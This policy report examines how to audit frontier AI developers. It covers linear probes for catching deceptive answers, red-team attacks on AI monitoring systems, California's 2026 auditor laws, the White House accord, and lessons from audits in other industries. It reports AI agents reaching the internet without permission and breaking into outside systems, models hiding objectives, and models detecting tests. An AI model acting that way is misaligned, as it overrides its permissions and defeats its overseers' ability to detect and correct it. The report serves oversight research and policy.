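An auditor with access to a model's internals can study them as well as the model's behavior. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that looks for a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it works. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu describe, probes caught between 95% and 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another, teams searched for a hidden objective in a model without knowing what it was, and those with tools for examining internals did much better than a team without access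 to the data.

Even such an accurate probe would produce many false alarms if deception were rare. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive answers in a set of 100,000, but it would also flag about 1,000 honest ones. Only around 9% of the answers it flagged would be deceptive. Researchers also have to train a probe on known examples of deception, so it might miss a kind that nobody has thought of.

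Seth and Sankarapu accept that research on model internals is not yet mature enough to close the gap. They want evaluators in the existing voluntary pre-release tests to have enough access to gather three kinds of evidence: linear probes, experiments that change a model's internal values to see how its output changes, and comparisons of the model before and after training. This would be a big step for most companies, because evaluators would need the model's weights or something close to them.

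Auditors can also avoid this problem by examining company records. Logs of a model's ordinary work show what it did when it had less reason to suspect a test. The records can also show what staff knew and when. About six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. An auditor who read the logs in June could have asked why the tests were continuing.

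An auditor can also test the safeguards instead of trying to prove that a model has no bad intentions. Behavioural tests suit this task better, since one successful attack proves that a weakness exists, though a failed attack proves much less. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with a colleague from Redwood Research. Seth and Sankarapu object that such safeguards leave the model's underlying tendencies unchanged.

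Staff can tell an auditor things that logs and probes don't reveal, such as which tests the company dropped for lack of time. They are less useful for measurement, as the Slack polls suggest. They also have to feel free to talk. Anthropic says it encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, but an employee may also want protection before telling an outsider about a manager's mistake.

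## California's auditor registry and the White House accord of September 2026

In September 2026, California passed two laws about AI auditors, and the White House signed an accord on AI safety with six companies. The laws and the accord both rely on outsiders to check AI developers, but neither legally requires an audit.

Governor Newsom signed the California laws on 9 September. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state officially recognise organisations with expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the committee that had proposed SB 53's audit requirement a year earlier. Both laws cover AI in general, not only frontier models.

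### How California will recognise auditors

SB 813 calls a recognised auditor an independent verification organisation, or IVO. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for recognition. Companies, nonprofits and universities can apply. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they intend to use.

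The agency has to consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, handles conflicts of interest properly and is not controlled by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. Illinois has a similar rule for its compulsory audits. The agency must also decide when to suspend an IVO or end its designation, for example for misrepresentations in an audit report or lapses in cybersecurity.

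These criteria are sensible but general. The law leaves the harder question of how to measure an AI system's danger to the agency and its working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors have a reason to point out weaknesses in each other's methods, but they also share an interest in standards they can all pass. The law sets no deadline for the agency to recognise its first IVO.

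Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its standards and methods, and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. The law does not require the report to include what the IVO found at any company, so the report could help people judge an auditor, but they would learn little from it about the developers.

SB 813 expressly allows companies to develop, deploy and operate AI in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit, and IVOs do not have to offer compliance audits. McNerney's California State Senate press release calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". CIO Dive describes it as establishing how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, which could give the impression that developers must pass such an assessment.

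### What an audit is worth in court

Audits are voluntary, but SB 813 gives developers a modest legal incentive to get one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system against a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

If a hospital sues a developer because an AI agent disabled its computers, the developer can present its audit as evidence that it took care. The hospital can argue that the auditor missed the problem, and the court decides how much the audit counts. A court would probably have considered such evidence anyway, so the provision may not add much. It also requires only that an audit took place, so a company that did badly could still cite the provision, although the hospital would presumably ask to see the report.

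Developers also take on little legal risk by not taking part, because failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable.

An earlier version of the bill offered developers much more. Private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models as safe, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured party showed otherwise.

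That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and just as strong a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. Legislators were probably right to drop it while nobody knew how to certify a frontier model reliably. They also dropped a later plan for a state commission on AI standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) records that the state Senate first passed the bill by 31 votes to 7. The Senate approved the final version by 37 to 0.

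### The registry of auditors

AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to open an online registry by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

A check on whether a large developer follows its safety framework would qualify as an audit, because SB 53 makes that a legal requirement. A test of how well a model can hack would probably not qualify on its own. A company could therefore try to avoid the registry rules by commissioning an "evaluation" instead, though the definition depends on what the auditor examines, not what the contract calls the work.

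The 2025 draft's definition, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, covered only audits that another state law required. SB 53's audit clause would have required such an audit, but it was removed. The final definition also includes voluntary audits, so the registry can be useful without the clause.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, its certifications, the state laws it works under, and a description of its procedures and the standards it applies. Registration does not test the auditor's competence, and the agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. But auditors must print their registration number on their advertisements, and some customers will probably take it for a mark of quality.

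The rules on conduct are stricter. An auditor may not have financial or business ties that could be expected to impair its independence, apart from a reasonable fee. It may not audit a system it helped design. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in the matter under audit while at the company in the previous 12 months.

While an audit is under way, the people doing it may not look for a job at the company. An earlier version would have barred them from taking one for a further 12 months, the kind of cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Without it, an auditor who hopes to work for an AI company can write a gentle report and apply the next day. (Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.)

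The auditor's report must cover whether the company followed the internal safety standards that fall within the audit's scope. It must also describe the audit's limits, including any important gaps in the auditor's access. This would help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, but the auditor only has to give the report to the company it audited. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep its supporting documents for at least 10 years, so an investigator with a subpoena might be able to use them later.

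AB 1405 protects an audit firm's employees if they report their own firm for breaking the registry law. It does not protect them if they report a danger at the AI company, so the gap that SB 53 left for outside auditors remains. The state can remove a firm that breaks the rules from the registry and refer it to the attorney general, but must first give the firm a chance to correct or contest the violation.

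### Objections to state-approved auditors

BSA, a trade association for software companies, objected that SB 813 could move California away from international standards. Developers sell AI across borders and would rather not need a different kind of approved auditor in every state. But BSA welcomed the instruction to align California's criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. The law also requires the agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, if they are good enough.

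The objection would be stronger if there were a settled international standard for auditing frontier developers. Without one, California is more likely to fill a gap than to contradict anything. Its criteria could also help Illinois, whose auditors must follow "generally accepted" standards that nobody has yet written, but they are due only on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois requirement starts.

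The California Chamber of Commerce had called an earlier version of AB 1405 premature for lack of standards. Lawmakers more or less conceded the point in the final law, which tells auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The largest developers have been less hostile to audits than the trade associations have. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supported the Illinois act, which makes audits compulsory.

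Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit" and that the California laws were a first step towards future requirements. They could well be, since a legislature that wants to require audits in 2029 will have a list of auditors. But neither the Illinois requirement nor California's registry will be in force in 2027. If many frontier developers have audits that year, the White House accord will probably be a bigger reason than state law.

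### What six companies promised the White House

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though the White House later listed SpaceX in place of xAI. The accord followed the summer's intrusions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic alone had reported four cases by then.

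The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
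3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The third commitment deals with a more useful question than SB 53's audit clause, which covered only whether a company followed its own framework. OpenAI's test environment failed to contain its agents in July, which would count as a failed control under the commitment even if staff had followed every written procedure.

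The fourth could help when executives ignore bad news. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It is harder to keep such warnings from a board committee that hears directly from auditors. But OpenAI had already accepted safety oversight by a committee of its nonprofit's board in 2025, and this did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

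The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the accord, turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

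Meta signed the accord after refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice. The accord commits companies to much less, and a request from the president is probably also harder to turn down. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but are not among the accord's six signatories.

### The deadlines announced in December

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

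| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check whether the company is complying | 31 January 2027 |

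The order is awkward because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could comment on the draft standards during that month, but it would then be checking a system it had helped to design. From 2029, AB 1405 will forbid this in California if the auditor's contribution was substantial.

Four weeks is also a short time to choose an auditor, so companies that did not start looking in September will probably turn to firms they already work with. A contract signed on 30 December would meet the deadline even if the auditor did not start work until the summer because, as Stan points out, there is no deadline for finishing the work.

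The announced terms do not include a common standard for the audits, so each auditor may apply the minimum standards that its own client wrote. Six audits could then all be favourable even if the developers' levels of safety were quite different.

The accord also does not settle who counts as an auditor. It accepts an "auditor or evaluator", and a company could argue that an outside test of one model is enough, even though that test would not cover the company's security or decisions. The company could also choose the most basic of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues describe, in which the auditor relies heavily on the company's honesty.

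The auditor reports to the board committee. The companies have not announced any duty to publish the results or show them to the government, so the public may learn only that each company hired an auditor.

No penalties have been announced for missing a deadline. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling it "nonbinding". Other laws could still give the promises some force. If a large developer writes its external audit into its safety framework, SB 53 requires it to carry out the audit until it openly changes the framework. A company that falsely advertised an audit could also face a consumer-protection lawsuit, since California's case against OpenAI already rests partly on assurances the state says were untrue.

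### The bill blocked in the Senate

Congress had not produced a binding alternative. On the morning of the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that negotiations had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

An AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, did not pass either. A Republican objection blocked it, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026), published two days after the signing. The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency. A single senator can block an attempt to pass a bill by unanimous consent, so such an objection does not show how a majority would have voted. Warner vowed to keep pushing the bill.

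The Senate talks on legislation had stalled before anyone signed the accord. The accord may make them harder to restart, because opponents of a law can now say that the companies are already hiring auditors.

### Comparison with the 2025 audit clause

The table compares both schemes with the clause that legislators removed from SB 53. The last column covers only the terms that the White House and the companies have announced.

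| | SB 53 audit clause, July 2025 | SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have an audit | Yes, every year | None | A voluntary promise by six companies |
| Start | 2030 | Criteria for IVOs by 2028, registry by 2029 | Auditors hired by the end of 2026 |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the company followed its framework, and whether the framework was clear enough to judge | In a covered audit, the controls needed to comply with state law | Whether the company's safety controls work |
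| Who may be an auditor | An "independent" auditor, undefined, with experts in compliance and AI safety | For covered audits, any registered auditor that meets the conduct rules | An independent "auditor or evaluator" |
| Access to the company | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | No guaranteed access, but the auditor must report important gaps | Not announced |
| Who sees the results | The attorney general gets a summary; the public gets anonymised, combined results | The audited company | The board committee |
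| Penalties | Fines for developers and auditors | Removal of the auditor from the registry, and referral to the attorney general | None announced |

The California laws of 2026 are better than the 2025 clause on auditor independence, which the clause did not define. They are worse on access, because a developer can hire an independent auditor and show it very little. The accord is the fastest of the three and addresses the best question, but so far it has the weakest rules for ensuring an honest answer.

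### Whether to start with voluntary audits

A good reason to start voluntarily is that audits can begin sooner. If the companies keep their word, they will have auditors in place a year before Illinois requires them and three years before SB 53's clause would have taken effect. That is a long time when AI developers release new models every few months.

Voluntary audits also let people find out what works before legislators set the details in law. Nobody has yet audited a whole frontier developer, and a law written today might require a lot of paperwork and miss the real dangers. If a voluntary method proves useless, the next auditor can drop it.

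The accord could also ease the shortage of auditors that worried critics of the 2025 clause. Demand from six wealthy companies at once is a decent substitute for a mandate, at least at first. If a full audit takes about five people a year, a rough guess based on METR's work at Anthropic, the six companies would need about 30 people in total, which seems achievable.

One argument against a voluntary scheme is that the companies with the most to hide can decline to join, leave when an audit becomes uncomfortable, or hire an undemanding auditor. Anthropic was already letting METR examine its research before it signed the accord, so the accord's promise requires less change from Anthropic than from a company that had kept outsiders away. Such a company also has the strongest reason to interpret the promise narrowly.

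All six companies have promised to hire an auditor, so hiring one won't show which of them are careful. To judge that, readers would need to know how strict each auditor was and what it found, and the companies haven't promised to publish either.

Voluntary promises also tend to weaken when they become expensive. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late in 2025 despite its pledges, and publishing a report costs much less than delaying a model after an auditor finds a faulty control. The signatories will also write the common standards together, and they may settle on what they all already do.

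A voluntary period makes most sense as a trial with an end date. The accord has no end date, but Illinois partly provides one by requiring audits with published reports from 2028. Companies that use 2027 to work out how to be audited properly will find the compulsory audits much easier, while those that do the minimum under the accord may have to explain awkward findings in their first public report.

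## Whether disclosure and audits reduced harm in other industries

AI reporting laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on risk. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the first compulsory audits, in Illinois, start in 2028. Disclosure and audits have a much longer history in pollution control, accounting, restaurant inspection and heart surgery. In the best study, better audits cut pollution, but in another, publishing heart surgery results seems to have left the sickest patients worse off.

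### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that audits can reduce harm comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants there had to get an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as frontier developers will in Illinois.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system produced largely false results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, which at most plants was less than the cost of taking and analysing the required samples. The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements unannounced. The auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, while the engineers found 59% over it. Most of the auditors' readings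 fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The researchers and the state's pollution regulator then tried a different system on about half of 473 plants, chosen at random:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work at an average plant.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
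- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so better incentives are a more plausible explanation for the change than better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, gives the reduction as 28%.

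The evidence that pollution fell is less robust than the evidence that auditors became more honest. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few plants in the old system also had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell by almost half, although they give good reasons to think the extreme readings were real. The experiment lasted only two years, and it could not separate the effects of the four changes. Gujarat still adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015.

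### Financial audits and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 reformed financial audits in the United States but left companies paying their auditors. It put the auditors of listed companies under a nonprofit oversight body, which decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI modeled on this body. The act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, because a firm hoping for a consulting contract has a reason to write a favorable report.

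Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, wanted to go further and require companies to change auditors regularly, but the act did not include that requirement. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues mentioned the act and said more broadly that they knew of no reform in force anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

It is hard to tell how much fraud the Sarbanes-Oxley Act prevented, because it changed the rules for a whole market and left no randomly chosen group of companies under the old rules for comparison. Fraud is also hidden, so a fall in known frauds could mean that companies have become more honest or that auditors are missing more. In Gujarat, the researchers could settle this question by measuring the pollution themselves. The act is therefore a useful model of how to supervise auditors, but much weaker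 evidence that supervising them reduces harm.

The evidence that payment affects judgement is somewhat better in finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Credit rating is a concentrated market where an agency's reputation should matter a great deal, and AI auditing will probably be one too.

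### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported that inspection scores rose, that customers began to respond to hygiene, and that hospital cases of food poisoning fell by an estimated 20% relative to the rest of California.

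This became the standard example of successful disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the policy debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues set out to build on the finding with a trial in the Seattle area but ended up disputing it. The original study covered only 1995 to 1999. Using data from a much longer period, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began. The main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region, including in Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

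| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties and found a similar apparent effect of grading, even though none of those counties had changed its grading policy in those years.

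Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*. They find that hospital cases fell clearly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but concede that the difference from the rest of Southern California is not statistically significant. They suggest that the grades may also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. This is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation. Salmonella fell by 41% in Orange County in 1998, twice as much as in Los Angeles, so the grades would have to have had a very strong effect in Orange County.

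Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so the grades may well have changed how restaurants and their customers behaved. The evidence that the grades prevented illness is much weaker. Ho and colleagues add in a working-paper version that a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital cases, so even a well-designed study could easily miss a large benefit.

### Report cards for heart surgery

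New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were and eventually named individual surgeons. Several studies then found that fewer of New York's surgery patients were dying.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested a less encouraging explanation, that surgeons improved their published death rates by turning away risky patients. Surgeons can do this because they know things about their patients that the official risk adjustment misses. The study covered elderly Americans who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack.

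In the two states with report cards, bypass surgery became slightly more common than the trend elsewhere would have predicted, but only among healthier patients. Sicker patients, meaning those with a hospital stay in the year before their heart attack, had more repeat heart attacks, and their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by just over two percentage points from a base of about 9%. Their death rate rose significantly in only one version of the analysis. When the researchers looked only at people who had surgery, as earlier studies had done, the death rate appeared to fall by about one percentage point. The published numbers had improved largely because surgeons were operating on healthier people.

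In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

The study covers at most the first four years, so it could have missed later improvements. One early benefit was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. Dranove and colleagues think report cards could work if they covered everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had an operation, since hospitals would then have less control over which patients were counted.

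SB 53 has a gap like the one in the surgery report cards, because a developer can avoid publishing unfavorable test results by keeping a model in-house.

### Applying the lessons to frontier AI

Disclosure worked best when there was something definite to measure, someone could act on the result, someone independent checked it, and a bad result hurt the organization being measured. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

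Measurement is the biggest problem in comparing AI with other industries. Two engineers can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare their results, but no comparable instrument measures how dangerous an AI model is. Even METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely depending on its assumptions.

Catastrophes are also so rare that counting them would reveal little about whether a law works. Suppose a law halves the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of a decade without one would be about 90% with the law and 82% without it. After ten years without a catastrophe, someone who initially thought the law was equally likely to work this well or do nothing should put the chance that it worked at only 53%.

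Regulators could instead count more frequent events, such as how often agents enter systems without permission or how often safeguards fail under attack. These counts would measure catastrophic risk indirectly, roughly as kitchen inspections measure the risk of food poisoning. Lower counts would be welcome, but they would not prove that catastrophic risk had fallen, and companies could lower them by looking less hard for these events.

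Tests can also mislead if the subject knows about them. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could switch on their pollution controls for the day. AI models that detect a test cause a similar problem, even if the developer didn't intend it. The engineers' visits in Gujarat were unannounced, and the closest equivalent for AI is probably examining logs of a model's ordinary work from dates the auditor picks.

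Who can act on disclosed information depends on the kind of harm. Diners can eat somewhere else. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of the review site Yelp in San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get a second one. Heart patients seem to have had less influence. The medical news site MDedge reports that Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein, who studied New York's report cards from 1989 to 2002, found no shift of patients towards better-rated hospitals.

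AI users are even less able to protect themselves, because switching chatbots does not keep them safe from a pathogen that someone else made with the one they stopped using. A regulator therefore has to take most of the action, as in Gujarat, where the audit reports went to the pollution board. Publication may still help by putting pressure on officials. In neighbouring Maharashtra, where the authorities publish star ratings of factories, J-PAL says pilot results suggest that a rated plant is more likely to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator. The EU's AI Office is better placed to act than California's attorney general, because it can have a model withdrawn from the market, while the attorney general can seek only fines under SB 53.

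Checks on accuracy are the easiest part to copy. The Gujarat experiment could not isolate their effect, but some evidence weakly suggests that they mattered. Auditors' pollution readings jumped just as the bonus for accuracy began. Under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately after engineers had rechecked one of their plants. An AI regulator could pay a second team to repeat a random sample of an auditor's work.

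Assigning AI auditors at random would be harder, because few firms are qualified and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for fields like this. A central fund seems more practical. New York already makes large developers share the running costs of its AI office, and a state could collect audit fees the same way.

Independent checkers also need to agree with one another. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much for its grades to be reliable. AI auditors will probably disagree more, because they don't have a standard form to fill in as restaurant inspectors do.

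The dirtiest plants in Gujarat risked the most severe penalties if auditors reported their pollution honestly. The regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, and about 10% of the plants had lost a utility connection at least once in the year before the experiment. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator took severe action over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for readings less than 1.5 times the limit. This lower risk of punishment probably explains why mildly polluting plants barely changed.

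A later experiment in Surat, one of Gujarat's largest cities, found that putting a price on pollution reduced it even where emissions were already well measured. All 344 factories were already using devices that sent live readings of their emissions. According to J-PAL, half of them, chosen at random, then joined a market for pollution permits and polluted 20% to 30% less than the others.

The American state laws are weak by this standard because their maximum fines are tiny for a large developer. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, so it is much more likely to change decisions if the AI Office uses it.

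The surgery report cards also suggest that bad results affect people more when they are named. Jha and Epstein found that surgeons with low ratings were more likely to retire or stop practising. Wang, Hockenberry and colleagues found that poorly rated surgeons in Pennsylvania did fewer operations, while the number done at hospitals did not change, whatever the hospital's rating. This modestly supports requiring a named executive to sign a developer's safety reports, as SB 1047 would have done.

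### The case against mandates

Some scholars think compulsory disclosure usually fails. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, legal scholars whom Ho and colleagues quote, have called it a "spectacular failure". For frontier AI, the main worries are that mandates will produce useless paperwork, lead companies to promise less, help attackers, or make people feel safer than they are.

The objection that such requirements produce only paperwork fits Gujarat's original audit system fairly well. Plants bought reports that nobody believed, and the regulator hardly looked at them. Industry asked a court to scrap the requirement, partly because the regulator was not following up. AI developers could easily end up in a similar position, with safety staff writing quarterly summaries for an office that lacks the expertise to question them.

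But the plants in the experiment filed the same kind of report, and the reports became useful once auditors had a reason to tell the truth. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. These figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution, and no comparable estimate exists for AI. Nobody can yet reliably value a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, or say how much safety research the paperwork displaces.

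The objection about vague promises is stronger, because a company that promises less under SB 53 has less to violate, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggested. Surgeons who avoided difficult patients responded to a similar incentive.

The best response is for a regulator, not the company, to set the standard. Gujarat's plants could not change the pollution limit, so they had to cheat or clean up. A regulator could likewise require every large developer to run a fixed set of tests on its most capable models, including those it uses only in-house, and report the results. The tests would need regular updates, and badly chosen ones could distract companies from more serious dangers. Without such a requirement, auditors could still point out commitments that are too vague to check, as the audit clause removed from SB 53 would have required. It is still unclear whether companies have become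 vaguer, but researchers could investigate by comparing frameworks from before and after the law took effect.

The older studies offer almost no evidence on whether disclosure helps attackers, because a criminal gains far less from a restaurant's hygiene score than from a description of a model's safeguards. The Gujarat audits offer some support for confidential reporting. The audit reports went to the regulator, and the worst plants still cut their pollution, so publication is not always necessary. But confidentiality protects sensitive details only as well as the regulator and the auditors secure their computers, and confidential reporting works only if the regulator has real powers and is willing to use them.

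False assurance may be the most dangerous problem, since a company or government that wrongly believes a model is safe may drop other precautions. In Gujarat, most of the plants that broke the particulate limit had auditors who reported them as compliant. The heart surgery case is in some ways more worrying, because even accurate death rates could give a misleading picture of how heart patients were doing. Similarly, an AI auditor could honestly confirm that a model passed every test, even if the tests had missed the danger.

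A defender of mandates can reply that companies will reassure the public with or without a law, and that outsiders are more likely to catch a false claim if the evidence behind it is on record. Researchers could expose both the fictional pollution readings and the misleading surgery results because they had official figures to compare with other data. Such comparisons help only if someone makes them in time, and the surgery study appeared more than 12 years after New York's first report card. None of these studies measured whether a favourable report makes the people in charge less careful.

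## Whether reporting and audits make the public trust AI developers

California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that greater transparency can advance public trust. Governor Newsom made a stronger claim when he signed the law in September 2025, saying it "builds public trust as this emerging technology rapidly evolves" (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The announcement contains no evidence that a similar law had ever increased people's trust in a company. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described the bill more cautiously, as using transparency to ensure safety and accountability.

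Company leaders made similar claims a year later, when they signed the White House accord. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying the industry's leaders would provide "oversight and transparency".

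OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was not at the meeting, told CNBC the same day that his company had to make confident safety cases "so that people don't have a bunch of anxiety". (A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.) The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Someone who heard about the halt might trust OpenAI more for stopping, or less for coming so close to a release. Both reactions are reasonable, so it is hard to predict how openness will affect trust, even in a simple case.

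### Dean Ball's doubt

Before SB 53 passed, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer that he did not think the average American would say "I'd really trust these AI companies more" if companies had to disclose how they limit biological risks. According to Transformer, most people were more worried about losing their jobs and about ChatGPT helping teenagers take their own lives, neither of which SB 53 covers.

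Ball's doubt is plausible, because a parent who worries about what a chatbot tells a lonely child learns nothing useful from a company's tests of whether its models help people make pathogens. But he offered no data, and he was speaking in 2025, before models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. More people may now care whether companies can control their models. SB 53 does address that, although its duty to report incidents probably did not cover even the attack on Hugging Face.

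Ball still thought SB 53 could be worth passing. The two views are consistent, because a rule can make people safer without their noticing. Airline passengers benefit when a mechanic has to sign maintenance records, even though hardly any passengers read them.

### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust from trustworthiness in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*. People give or withhold trust, so a company cannot produce it directly, while trustworthiness is a quality of the company itself. O'Neill argues that an audit should affect trust only by revealing whether the company is trustworthy.

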